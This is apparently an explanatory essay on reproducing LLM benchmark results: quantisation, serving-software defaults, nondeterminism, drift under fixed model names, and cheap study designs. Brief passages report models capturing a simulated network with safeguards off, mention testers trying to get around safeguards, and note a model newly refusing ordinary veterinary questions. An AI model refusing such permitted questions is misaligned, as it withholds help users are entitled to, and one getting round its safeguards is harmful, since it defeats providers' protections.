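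One plausible reason for the difference is that some models were closer to complying than others. A small numerical change can alter the response when refusing and helping are about equally likely, but it won't affect a firm refusal. If so, quantisation would matter most for borderline requests and for models with weak safety training. But Pape and colleagues didn't trace the cause of the 8.9-point difference, and some of the programs also altered the prompt or the sampling rules. Until someone measures refusals directly, evaluators shouldn't assume that a quantised model with the same mathematics score is equally safe.

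### One set of weights on six programs

Pape and colleagues designed their main experiment to isolate the effect of the serving software. They compared five programs (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. All six ran the same five models in FP16 on one H100, with the same prompts, one request at a time. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and repeated every test with 12 seeds. The table shows the difference in points between the best and worst program.

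| Model | GPQA (science) | GSM8K (mathematics) | SimpleQA (facts) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

In the worst case, the DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on GSM8K with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama. Its answers differed between the two programs on more than 360 of the 1,319 questions. Repeating the test on Ollama wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the score was the same with all 12 seeds.

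Most of this gap came from Ollama's default settings. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts that the researchers had already formatted, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised tokens that had already appeared. Such a penalty typically divides a repeated token's score, if positive, by a fixed number, here 1.1. In the earlier example with scores of 2.00 and 1.95, if only the leading token had already appeared, its score would fall to 1.82 and the other token would win. This penalty is poorly suited to mathematics, where a solution has to repeat the same numbers, and switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points.

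LMDeploy added the same kind of marker to the DeepSeek model's prompts. Removing it raised the GSM8K score from 73.5% to 78.2%, which put every program except Ollama within 0.3 points of the reference. The headline figure of 16.6 points therefore mostly reflects hidden settings that a careful tester could correct.

Numerical differences remained after these corrections, and they mattered more on GPQA. The marker didn't affect Qwen3 4B, and switching off the penalty didn't change its score, yet its GPQA results still differed between programs by 4.1 points, or about eight of the 198 questions. Pape and colleagues found that tiny differences built up from layer to layer until they changed a token. They found no single faulty layer in the models.

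The order of the models was much more stable than their scores. In 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, the models ranked in the same order as on transformers. In the remaining case, DeepSeek's model scored half a point above Qwen3 4B on GPQA with LMDeploy, but 2.5 points below it with transformers. LMDeploy picks arbitrarily when two tokens have exactly the same score. When the researchers made it choose by a fixed rule, as PyTorch does, Qwen3 4B moved back into the lead. Most of the models' scores were far apart to begin with, so the 19 stable rankings are weak evidence that two leading models one point apart would keep their order.

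### Why the same request can get different answers at temperature zero

OpenAI's demonstration showed that the same request can get several different replies even at a temperature of zero, where the reply should always be the same. One cause is the rounding noise described earlier, which depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers.

Between 256 and 512, for example, the BF16 format can represent only even numbers. If a processor adds 1 to 256, it rounds the exact result, 257, back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two 1s together first, the total is 258. Real servers often keep running totals at higher precision, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

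Batch size affects the order of addition because a server splits each long sum among parts of the processor, and the fastest way to split it can depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. Customers cannot control this. Pape and colleagues processed one request at a time in their main experiment to avoid such effects, citing Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines.

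Caching can have a similar effect. Many servers save the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. This splits the processing of the prompt into separate pieces, which changes the order of additions. When Pape and colleagues turned caching off, the DeepSeek model's GPQA score rose by 3.5 points on Ollama and fell by 0.5 points on llama.cpp.

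Such small changes matter mostly when the top two tokens have close scores. Felicio found that BF16 token scores are so coarse that the top two were exactly equal at a median of 1.16% of steps. At that rate, a 2,000-token reply contains about 23 exact ties, and any of them can change the text that follows.

The total score usually changes much less than the generated text. When Pape and colleagues processed four requests at a time instead of one, GSM8K scores changed by at most about half a point. Moving from an H100 to an L40, a different NVIDIA processor, changed them by at most one point. Commercial servers handle much larger and more varied batches, so their results may differ more.

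In most of the tests with one program, one processor and one request at a time, all 12 runs gave the same score. Randomness is avoidable in principle, so Pape and colleagues ask developers of serving software to offer a slower mode that always calculates the same way. Two different programs could still produce different text even if each had such a mode. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several APIs with greedy decoding (temperature zero) and never got exactly the same text as from their own copies of the two models, so different text at this setting is not evidence of quantisation.

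### How often papers name the software

Readers often can't find out which program produced a published score. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a quantised copy of Qwen3 235B to read the relevant ones and identified 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight models.

Of these papers, 2,257 gave no link to code, and only 36% of those named the serving program. Another 460 linked to a code repository that was empty, deleted or limited to documentation. Among the repositories with usable code on GitHub, about a third didn't list the software that the code needed. The remaining 3,860 did, though the list might not specify exact versions. Reporting is therefore patchy, but a reader can often find the program in the code, so the claim that papers "rarely" name their software somewhat overstates the problem.

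The code that marks answers can affect a score as much as the serving program can. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one 16-bit model's replies, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was one model on one task, but the difference is twice the widest gap between serving programs.

### The size of the effects, and what carries over to closed models

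The table brings together the effects on capability scores. "Small" means up to about 10 billion parameters.

| Change | Small models | Larger models | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 bits | Usually under 1 point, with outliers of 5 or more | About 1 point or less | Individual tasks in small, older models |
| 16 to 4 bits, good conversion | About 0 to 2 points | About 0 to 2 points | Competition mathematics |
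| 16 to 4 bits, simple rounding | 11 points on reasoning for Qwen3 4B | No clear loss for Qwen3 30B, but 43% more thinking | Competition mathematics |
| 16 to 3 bits | 5 to 27 points on reasoning | 0 to 10 points on reasoning | Competition mathematics and programming |
| Different serving program, default settings | Up to 17 points | Up to 6 points | Reasoning models |
| Numerical details of one program | Up to 3.5 points | Not isolated | GPQA, with its 198 questions |
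| Batch of four instead of one | Up to 0.5 points | Not measured | Only GSM8K tested |

The 8-bit results probably carry over best to frontier closed models. Larger models tend to tolerate rounding better, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama lost almost nothing in FP8. Frontier developers can also use their full knowledge of the training data to choose a conversion method, and can test it on far more tasks than outsiders can. If one of them moved a model from 16 to 8 bits without announcing it, most published benchmark scores would probably stay within their usual noise.

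The 4-bit results are harder to apply to commercial models. The drop in scores may be smaller than these experiments suggest if a developer trains its model for 4 bits, or larger if it hastily converts an old one. Frontier models also work on longer and harder tasks than the small models in most of these studies, and harder tasks produced larger drops. A one-point drop on school mathematics is therefore a poor guide to the drop on a task that takes an agent several hours.

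Ollama's default settings are probably a poor guide to a developer's own API. Anthropic and OpenAI control the prompt format and normally test the software they sell, although Anthropic's faults in 2025 show that such tests can miss serious errors. But the same arithmetic applies to closed models, which also run in batches, on several kinds of processor and with software that engineers keep changing, so two runs can differ by a point or two without any quantisation.

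## Repeating published evaluations of closed models

Two runs of the same model can differ by a point or two, so a slightly different score doesn't refute a published one. The aim of a repeat determines what it can show. A tester may want to reproduce the score on the same endpoint within a few days, mainly to check the original work. They may want to reproduce it under the same model name months later, which works only if the provider has kept the service stable. Or they may want to confirm the claim the score was meant to support, for example that one model programs better than another.

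Reproducing a score exactly doesn't show that the claim based on it is true, because the model may have seen the test questions during training. A claim may also be true even if nobody can reproduce the score behind it.

### How much two runs should differ

The usual standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This includes the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark. A tester who reuses the same questions faces only the luck of each answer. If p(i) is the model's chance of answering question i correctly, the standard error of a run is then

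√(Σ p(i) · (1 − p(i))) / n

Suppose a model always solves 45 of 100 questions, never solves 35, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its average score is 55%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 5.0 points, but repeated runs on the same questions have a standard error of only 2.2. The difference between two runs has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the second score will normally be within about 6 points of the first.

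Testers can estimate this variation by asking each question several times. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on GPT-4o mini and a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a comparison of two samples from an unchanged model a "null test". Any difference between the samples is noise, and a later difference has to be larger to count as evidence that the model changed.

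The GPT-4o mini study left out runs that ended in an API error or a refusal. Excluding these runs is reasonable when measuring variation in wording, but in a benchmark it can change the score considerably, as happened with OpenAI's o3.

### OpenAI's o3 before and after its release

In December 2024 OpenAI let the nonprofit ARC Prize test an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task, which took about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

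The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. The released model could process images, was tuned for chat and products, and offered less computation per task. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but hadn't directly trained the released model on any of them.

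Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the December scores, because no public endpoint ever served o3-preview. The drop in scores also isn't evidence that OpenAI quantised or reduced o3 after releasing it, since customers never had the stronger version.

Even the April scores depend on how the tester treats missing answers. At medium effort, o3 answered 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Counting only the answered tasks would give 57%. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished early tended to be easier. Depending on the 63 missing answers, the full score could have been from about 30% to 93%, so it is unclear how close the released o3 could have come to the preview.

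In December, ARC Prize made the broader claim that o3 adapted to new problems far better than earlier GPT models. This still held after the change of model, since 53% is far above GPT-4o's 5%. A claim that customers would soon be able to buy a system scoring 76% would have been wrong.

### The retest after the price cut

After OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% in June 2025, ARC Prize retested the snapshot `o3-2025-04-16`. Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance* quotes ARC Prize as saying it "observed no difference in performance" from the original results. The quoted statement doesn't include scores, the number of runs or the effort level, but the article says the retest "confirms" that OpenAI didn't swap the model.

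With 100 tasks and a score of 53%, the usual standard error is 5.0 points. If ARC Prize had used different tasks in April and June, the difference between the two scores would have had a standard error of 7.1 points, and identical scores would have been compatible with a true drop of up to about 14 points. ARC Prize presumably reused the same tasks, which makes the comparison much more precise. If around ten results changed by chance, as in the example with 20 uncertain questions, identical scores would make a true drop of more than about 6 points unlikely. Including ARC Prize's 400 public tasks would have reduced the margin of error further.

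Such a retest would probably have revealed a large reduction. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 42% at medium effort, and o3 itself scored 41% at low effort, so switching to either would have lowered the score by 11 or 12 points. But a careful conversion to 8 bits usually lowers a score by less than a point. If 10% of results changed between runs, ARC Prize would have needed about 7,800 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop. The retest therefore supports OpenAI's statement that this was the "same exact model" but does not rule out quantisation.

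Customers had another reason that month to suspect that o3 had been weakened. In *OpenAI dropped price of o3*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users noticed that the company now listed a rating of 2517 for o3 on Codeforces, a programming competition site, compared with 2706 at its launch. One user then learned from a footnote that OpenAI had switched to a harder set of questions because the old set had become too easy. The two ratings came from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show whether the model had changed.

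### Redirected names and retired models

A dated model name doesn't always keep referring to the same model. In May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected requests for the March version, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, to it. Developers protested in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's forum. One of them posted an API response in which the `model_version` field showed the May version, although the request was for the March one.

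Google had announced the redirection when it released the new model, according to the announcement quoted in another forum thread, but had given the protesters no advance notice. Some participants replied that Google's terms allow previews to change at any time. That is a fair legal defence, but a reader who sees "03-25" in a paper could still wrongly assume that the tester used the model from 25 March. Google later redirected the May version too, to `gemini-2.5-pro`, according to a reply on the same forum.

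The change made one published figure impossible to correct. Aider, an open-source programming tool with its own benchmark, had listed a cost of $6.32 for running the March model. Aider (2025) later found that a software package it relied on had left reasoning tokens out of the count. It released a version with the corrected package on 5 May, but by the time it explained the error two days later, the March model was no longer available for a rerun. Running the May model cost about $38, which suggests that the March figure may have been far too low, though the two models may have used different amounts of reasoning.

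With complete API responses, Aider might have been able to correct the cost without a rerun. Willison (2025) fixed a similar error in a Gemini plugin after noticing that the API reported answer and thinking tokens in separate fields.

Old scores often remain online after a model is no longer available. Artificial Analysis lists no remaining provider for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Princeton University's HAL leaderboard still shows the model's results on CORE-Bench Hard. It scored 22.22% with one agent program and 4.44% with another. Readers can compare these scores but can't rerun the model to check them. The fivefold gap also shows that the benchmark measured the agent program as well as the model.

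Researchers won't be able to repeat ARC Prize's evaluation of the released o3 once OpenAI retires that snapshot on 11 December 2026. A research group that wants to continue a long series of measurements should run the old and new models side by side before the old one is retired. Otherwise it can't tell later whether a jump in the results came from the new model or from a change in the test.

### Studies of drift since 2023

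*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changing behaviour in closed models, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both versions of each model were available at the same time. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

These figures don't show whether GPT-4 became worse at arithmetic, though its habits clearly changed. The test contained 500 primes and 500 composites, and the June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite. It would have scored about 2% on the primes alone and almost 100% on the composites alone. It also no longer wrote out its working when asked to, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

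Critics also pointed out that the study's programming test partly measured formatting. It counted only code that ran exactly as returned, so a correct program could fail because of extra marks around it. Those marks are a real fault for someone whose software pastes replies straight into a program, but testing whether GPT-4 could still program requires removing them before running the code.

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots with different names and showed that consecutive versions of a model can behave very differently, so a paper that reports only "GPT-4" is hard to repeat. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, wrongly cites the study as evidence that a model changed without a change of version name.

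*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT more closely, testing it monthly and daily on questions from 21 benchmarks. Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it found as smaller than 5%. The larger changes in their own study may partly reflect the tasks they chose, which were sensitive to whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

More recent projects have found changes in behaviour under the same model name. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. However, a result for an alias does not show whether snapshots are stable.

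*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it compares June and August results from a pinned model version. One component of the model's bias towards "yes" or "no" halved, while a related one stayed the same. The model also began refusing two questions about veterinary cases. In June it thought before answering in 59% of runs. When the researchers requested maximum effort to recover the earlier behaviour, it thought in every run but produced only about 80% as much thinking in total as in June. The weights may well have stayed the same while the rule for when the model thinks changed.

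Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tracked four GPT models on materials science tasks for 18 months and found that performance varied by 9 to 43%. They also found that models often gave different numerical answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Some of the long-term variation may therefore be ordinary noise, and a null test at each date would help to separate that noise from real changes over time.

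Even a careful test can miss a change in a model if it uses only one reasoning setting. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers to safety questions got steadily worse as that share grew, but with reasoning on, they hardly changed until it reached 90%. Deliberately retraining a small model is a much stronger intervention than rounding its weights, but the result means that a safety score measured at high reasoning effort may not apply to customers who use the same model at low effort.

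### Official tests on versions the public can't use

Some of the most important scores come from model configurations that were never sold to customers. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

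A customer who tried something similar through the public API might get a refusal. That wouldn't contradict the institute's result, because the institute measured what the models can do with the safeguards removed. Measuring how often an attacker using the public service would succeed requires a different test, in which the tester leaves the safeguards on and tries to get around them.

Outsiders can't repeat the score without the simulated network and OpenAI's cooperation. Other evaluators with similar access could still confirm the claim on their own networks, ideally without the setup error. If the institute corrects the error and a later model does worse, the harder starting position could be the reason.

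### A model, or a service on a date

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that a closed model's name doesn't identify the system an evaluator tested, because the name refers to whatever configuration the provider is running at that moment. In ordinary software, a security warning names particular versions of a program, and anyone can check a copy against a version's hash.

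They express this with a function r(i; c), the configuration that a name i reaches in context c, which includes the time, the user and the region. A name is stable over a set of contexts only if r(i; c) is the same in all of them. Otherwise, a claim about the model is "unbound". It may be true of the system that was tested, but later readers can't tell whether it applies to the one they are using.

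To test OpenAI's service against this standard, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 system fingerprints for six model names over two months. None of the names was stable, including the dated snapshots. This is strong evidence that the configuration served under a fixed name changes, but weaker evidence that scores change, because a fingerprint can change after an update that doesn't noticeably change the replies.

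Other evidence suggests that large changes to a named model are uncommon. Chauvin and colleagues, for instance, found no suspected change at 160 of the 189 endpoints they monitored, although their method ignored small shifts. It therefore makes sense to treat a closed model's score as a measurement of the service on a particular date, and to ask how much the service would have to change before conclusions drawn from the score no longer held.

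Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 60% on 500 questions. The standard error of the gap is 3 points if the results are independent, so the 95% margin is about 6 points. The gap could therefore shrink by about 4 points before the lead became doubtful. A two-point lead on the same test would already be doubtful, and any change in the service could reverse it. Most findings of large differences between models should therefore hold despite small changes in precision or software.

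Evidence that a model can be made to produce harmful output lasts longer than a claim that it refuses harmful requests. If a tester gets a model to write working instructions for an attack, the saved reply is permanent proof that the service could be made to do so on that date. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%, but only for the requests and configuration tested. A new filter, a new hidden prompt or a different rule for when the model reasons before answering could suddenly change that rate.

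### What to publish with a score

Researchers can't stop a provider from changing its service, but they can record enough about an evaluation for others to judge whether a later difference in results is surprising. The table lists details that most research groups could record without the provider's help.

| Item | What to record | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Provider, web address, cloud platform, region and speed mode | Faults that affect only some platforms |
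| Model | The name requested and the name in every response | Redirected names, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Dates | Start and end of each run, in UTC | Matching scores to incidents and updates |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, token limit, temperature, system prompt, tools and version of the agent software | Differences like the one between HAL's two agents |
| Metadata | Token counts, service tier and any fingerprint | Errors in cost, and unannounced changes in effort |
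| Raw outputs | Every reply, refusal, error and timeout, with the scoring code | Marking the same replies again under another rule |
| Repeat runs | Results for each question in each run | Separating noise from change |
| Check prompts | A small fixed set, run before and after the evaluation | Detecting later changes without a full rerun |

Current recommendations cover different parts of this record. Venugopal and colleagues advise reporting exact version names and dates. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* adds "behavioral anchors", which serve the same purpose as check prompts. Kaplan wants evaluators to report the reasoning setting and how large a change their test could have missed. ARC Prize insists on publishing cost alongside accuracy, because a model can often score higher by using more computation. The most neglected item may be the complete API response, which takes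 little storage and can't be recovered once the model is no longer available.

Authors can't always publish everything. Benchmark owners keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and replies to dangerous requests may themselves be harmful. ARC Prize publishes its testing software and o3's replies to the public tasks but keeps its other tasks secret. If even that is too risky, authors can publish the settings and summary results and let trusted researchers inspect the rest.

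Questions that the model answers correctly about half the time make better check prompts than questions it always gets right, which will rarely reveal a small change. Requests that it sometimes refuses are also more sensitive. The set should cover several kinds of behaviour, since an average can stay the same while one of them changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for all models, so the tester doesn't have to design a new one for each endpoint.

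That system combines the evidence with e-values, which let a tester check the results as often as they like. The running value starts at 1 and grows when new replies fit a change better than they fit a stable endpoint. If nothing has changed, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The chance of a false alarm would be far higher for a tester who ran an ordinary significance test every day and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05.

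## Research designs on a limited budget

Saving complete API responses costs almost nothing, but a research group may not be able to afford larger samples and repeat runs. A tight budget limits the number of questions, which increases sampling error. It also pushes researchers towards smaller models, lower reasoning effort, discount tiers and cheaper hosts, so they know less about how the system they tested relates to the one they want to write about.

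If *SE* is the sampling error of a score and *c* is the typical gap between the tested configuration and the intended one, and the two are independent, the total uncertainty is

√(SE² + c²)

On 198 questions at 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points. A typical gap of 1 point raises the total error only to 3.0, but a gap of 5 points, which might occur at a poorly documented host, raises it to 5.7. With 10,000 questions, the sampling error falls to 0.4 points, while the gap stays the same size. Nobody has measured this gap for a closed model, so these values are only illustrations. In a small study of an official API, sampling error is probably the larger problem.

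### What a frontier evaluation costs

Agents are the most expensive systems to test because they call the model many times per task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that testing nine models on nine benchmarks for Princeton's HAL leaderboard cost about $40,000. One run of GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, cost up to $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent replicates research papers, costs about $9,500 per run. Running the full set of HAL tests eight times would cost about $320,000.

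Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected prices in June for three frontier models using the same agent program. One pass over the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, and the most expensive pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost $2,270. Reasoning effort also affects cost. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task on its general index at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 at maximum effort.

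Ordinary questions are much cheaper, but the cost still depends heavily on the model. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), 350 calls cost about $100 on GPT-6 Astra, $72 on Claude Opus 5.5, $9 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and $1.08 on GPT-6 Luna. Prices for a given level of performance keep falling, but researchers who want to study the newest models have to pay what those models currently cost.

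Many papers don't study the strongest available models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the strongest model in each of 12,526 papers with the best model available when the paper appeared, and found that papers have trailed the frontier since mid-2023. Cost is one likely reason, although slow publication would produce a lag even if testing were free.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop of *d* between two endpoints, or between two dates at one endpoint, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If each run uses its own random sample of questions, the number needed per run is about

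n = 7.84 · 2p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the accuracy and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% and 80% requirements. If both runs use the same questions and a share *f* of the outcomes differ, the number is about

n = 7.84 · f / d²

The table assumes 80% accuracy and 10% differing outcomes. The last column uses the price of the medical device calls on GPT-6 Astra, about $0.29 each.

| Drop to detect | Questions per run, separate samples | Questions per run, same questions | Cost of both runs, same questions |
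|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 | 310 | $180 |
| 2 points | 6,270 | 1,960 | $1,120 |
| 1 point | 25,100 | 7,840 | $4,480 |

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calls the reduction in variance from reusing questions "free" and recommends the method for comparing any two models. Publishing results for each question lets later researchers use it too.

With 198 questions used twice, the researcher has at least an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it is about 6 points or more. A careful 8-bit conversion usually lowers the score by at most about 1 point, and the chance of detecting a 1-point drop is about 7%, barely more than the false-alarm rate. A small study therefore can't show whether its endpoint was mildly quantised.

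Real studies often have less information than their number of questions suggests, because models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with such groups of questions, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. Kaplan cites a 2026 study which found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. A reported standard error of 2.8 points would then really be between 4.7 and 7.

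Small gaps between published scores deserve the same caution. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What a cheaper study can still claim

OpenAI's *Cost optimization* advises customers to send fewer requests, use fewer tokens, choose a smaller model and consider its discount tiers. Researchers use the same methods, and each one limits what they can claim.

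| Saving | Claim the result supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller variant | How that variant performs | How the model family or its largest member performs |
| Random subset of a benchmark | The full score, with a wider margin | A difference of a few points |
| One run | The average success rate | Whether the model succeeds every time |
| Lower reasoning effort | Performance at that effort | The best the model can do |
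| Batch or discount tier | Performance in that tier | An exact match with the standard tier |
| Cheaper host | What that endpoint returned on those dates | How the developer's own service performs |

Smaller variants can come close to large models on simple tasks. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) compared models on 34 political text classification tasks. GPT-5.4 nano cost about $4 and averaged 0.632 on F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false positives. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.660 but would have cost about $71. The smaller model may well be good enough for a researcher who only needs the labels.

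Findings about how models behave are harder to generalise. Thelwall (2025), in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, asked models to rate academic work and compared their ratings with experts' scores. The correlation for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, was 83.8% as strong as for GPT-4o. Averaging five ratings noticeably improved the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but hardly helped Gemma. A researcher who had tested only Gemma might have concluded that repeated ratings were not worth the money for any language model.

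If a small variant of a model solves a problem, the larger variant probably can too, but a failure by the small variant is little evidence about the larger one. Safety results don't carry over reliably in either direction, because the larger model may have had different safety training and may be more capable of giving dangerous help.

Short benchmarks work well for ranking models on ordinary questions. Hugging Face describes work on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, that cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), another method keeps only 3% of the questions from six benchmarks. Such methods often use item response theory, which uses earlier models' answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

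Hugging Face reports that 100 selected questions can estimate a score on the 14,000-question MMLU test with an error of about 2%. A random sample of 100 has a standard error of 4 points at 80% accuracy, so careful selection helps. But this method assumes that questions that were hard for earlier models are also hard for the new one. Quantisation tends to reduce accuracy most on difficult problems, and a short test calibrated on unquantised models might not reflect that.

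A ranking that is accurate overall can also put closely matched models in the wrong order. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) finds that even random subsets of questions rank 12 models much as the full set does, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.86 to 0.99. At 0.86, about 5 of the 66 pairs of models are in the wrong order. The test is fairly easy to pass, as the paper acknowledges, because the same statistical model produced both the full ranking and the question difficulties used to score the subsets.

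Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten. According to Hugging Face, they can be cut by a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best without changing the rankings. Shi and colleagues reduce the cost of each task by stopping an agent once a classifier predicts with high confidence that it will succeed or fail. On SWE-bench Verified, this stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens. Each agent's score shifted by 1.1 points on average. That shift is acceptable when choosing between very different agents, but it is as large as the score change caused by quantisation in many models.

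**Running each question once** is often the right choice. Miller shows that asking every question a second time reduces the variance by a third if difficulty is evenly spread, but doubles the number of calls. Under the same assumption, 400 calls give a standard error of 2.5 points with 400 different questions and 2.9 points with 200 questions asked twice. Researchers should therefore use new questions while they have any left, and repeat questions mainly to measure noise or reliability.

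Agents can be much less reliable than their average success rate suggests. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which agents completed 60% of tasks in a single run, but only 25% in every one of eight runs. A paper based on one run can report the 60% but can't show that the agent is reliable.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, it is better to use the probability of the correct answer than a sampled answer. In Miller's example this cuts the variance by two thirds, as much as tripling the number of questions would. The method requires log probabilities, so developers that withhold them, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, make some research more expensive.

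Running GPT-6 Astra at lower reasoning effort costs about a quarter as much as running it at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis's figures. But a model won't always score higher with more effort. OpenAI's o3 gained 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 when ARC Prize raised its effort from low to medium, whereas Hugging Face reports that more effort reduced accuracy in most of HAL's runs. A researcher who can't afford high effort on the whole test can run a random subset at high effort to see whether the score rises or falls.

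Subscriptions also save money, but they may change the system under test. *FutureSim* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through coding plans costing about $220 a month each because, by its estimate, the API might cost ten times as much. Its results describe the models inside those coding products, whose prompts and default settings can change without affecting the API, as happened with Claude Code in 2026.

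### Do discount tiers serve the same model?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell slower access at half price and recommend it for evaluations. Anthropic's customers can submit up to 100,000 requests at a time and receive the results within 24 hours (Anthropic, *Batch processing*). OpenAI offers a similar service (OpenAI, *Batch API FAQ*). It also has a Flex tier, which answers requests individually but more slowly and is sometimes unavailable (OpenAI, *Flex processing*). Google lists "budget-constrained research" among the uses of its Flex tier.

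No provider states on these pages what precision its discounted service uses or promises that the weights are identical to those of the standard service, although Anthropic does promise unchanged quality in its premium fast mode. But batch requests use the ordinary model names, so Anthropic's promise of fixed weights for each name should cover them too.

The discount could also come from scheduling rather than a reduced model. Google says its Flex tier runs on off-peak capacity and that it can remove Flex requests when standard traffic rises. In *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*, Loher and Harrirou (2026) attribute the lower price to the requests' lower priority. A company that can delay requests can run them on processors that would otherwise be idle, so it can charge less without using a cheaper model.

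Users report mixed results with batch processing. In the Google forum thread *Performance degradation when using Batch prediction*, asifimran reported that Gemini was far worse at locating objects in images through the batch service. Another user in the thread found that batch replies broke the required format and used Google Search unexpectedly, which suggests different settings more than lower precision. In *Gemini Batch API vs Streaming API*, a user reported failure rates of about 30% in batch mode and 6% otherwise, apparently because replies ran out of output tokens. *PromptPack* (2026), which labels items for online recommendations, halved its token costs with batch processing, with no observed loss of accuracy. None of these reports is a controlled comparison of the weights.

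Some differences between tiers are documented. Anthropic's batch service doesn't support the automatic fallback to another model after a refusal, so researchers using it to reproduce a Claude Fable 5.2 score labelled "with fallback" have to resend the refused requests themselves. The batch service also lets some models write up to 300,000 tokens instead of the standard 128,000, and lets a model take more steps with server tools before it pauses.

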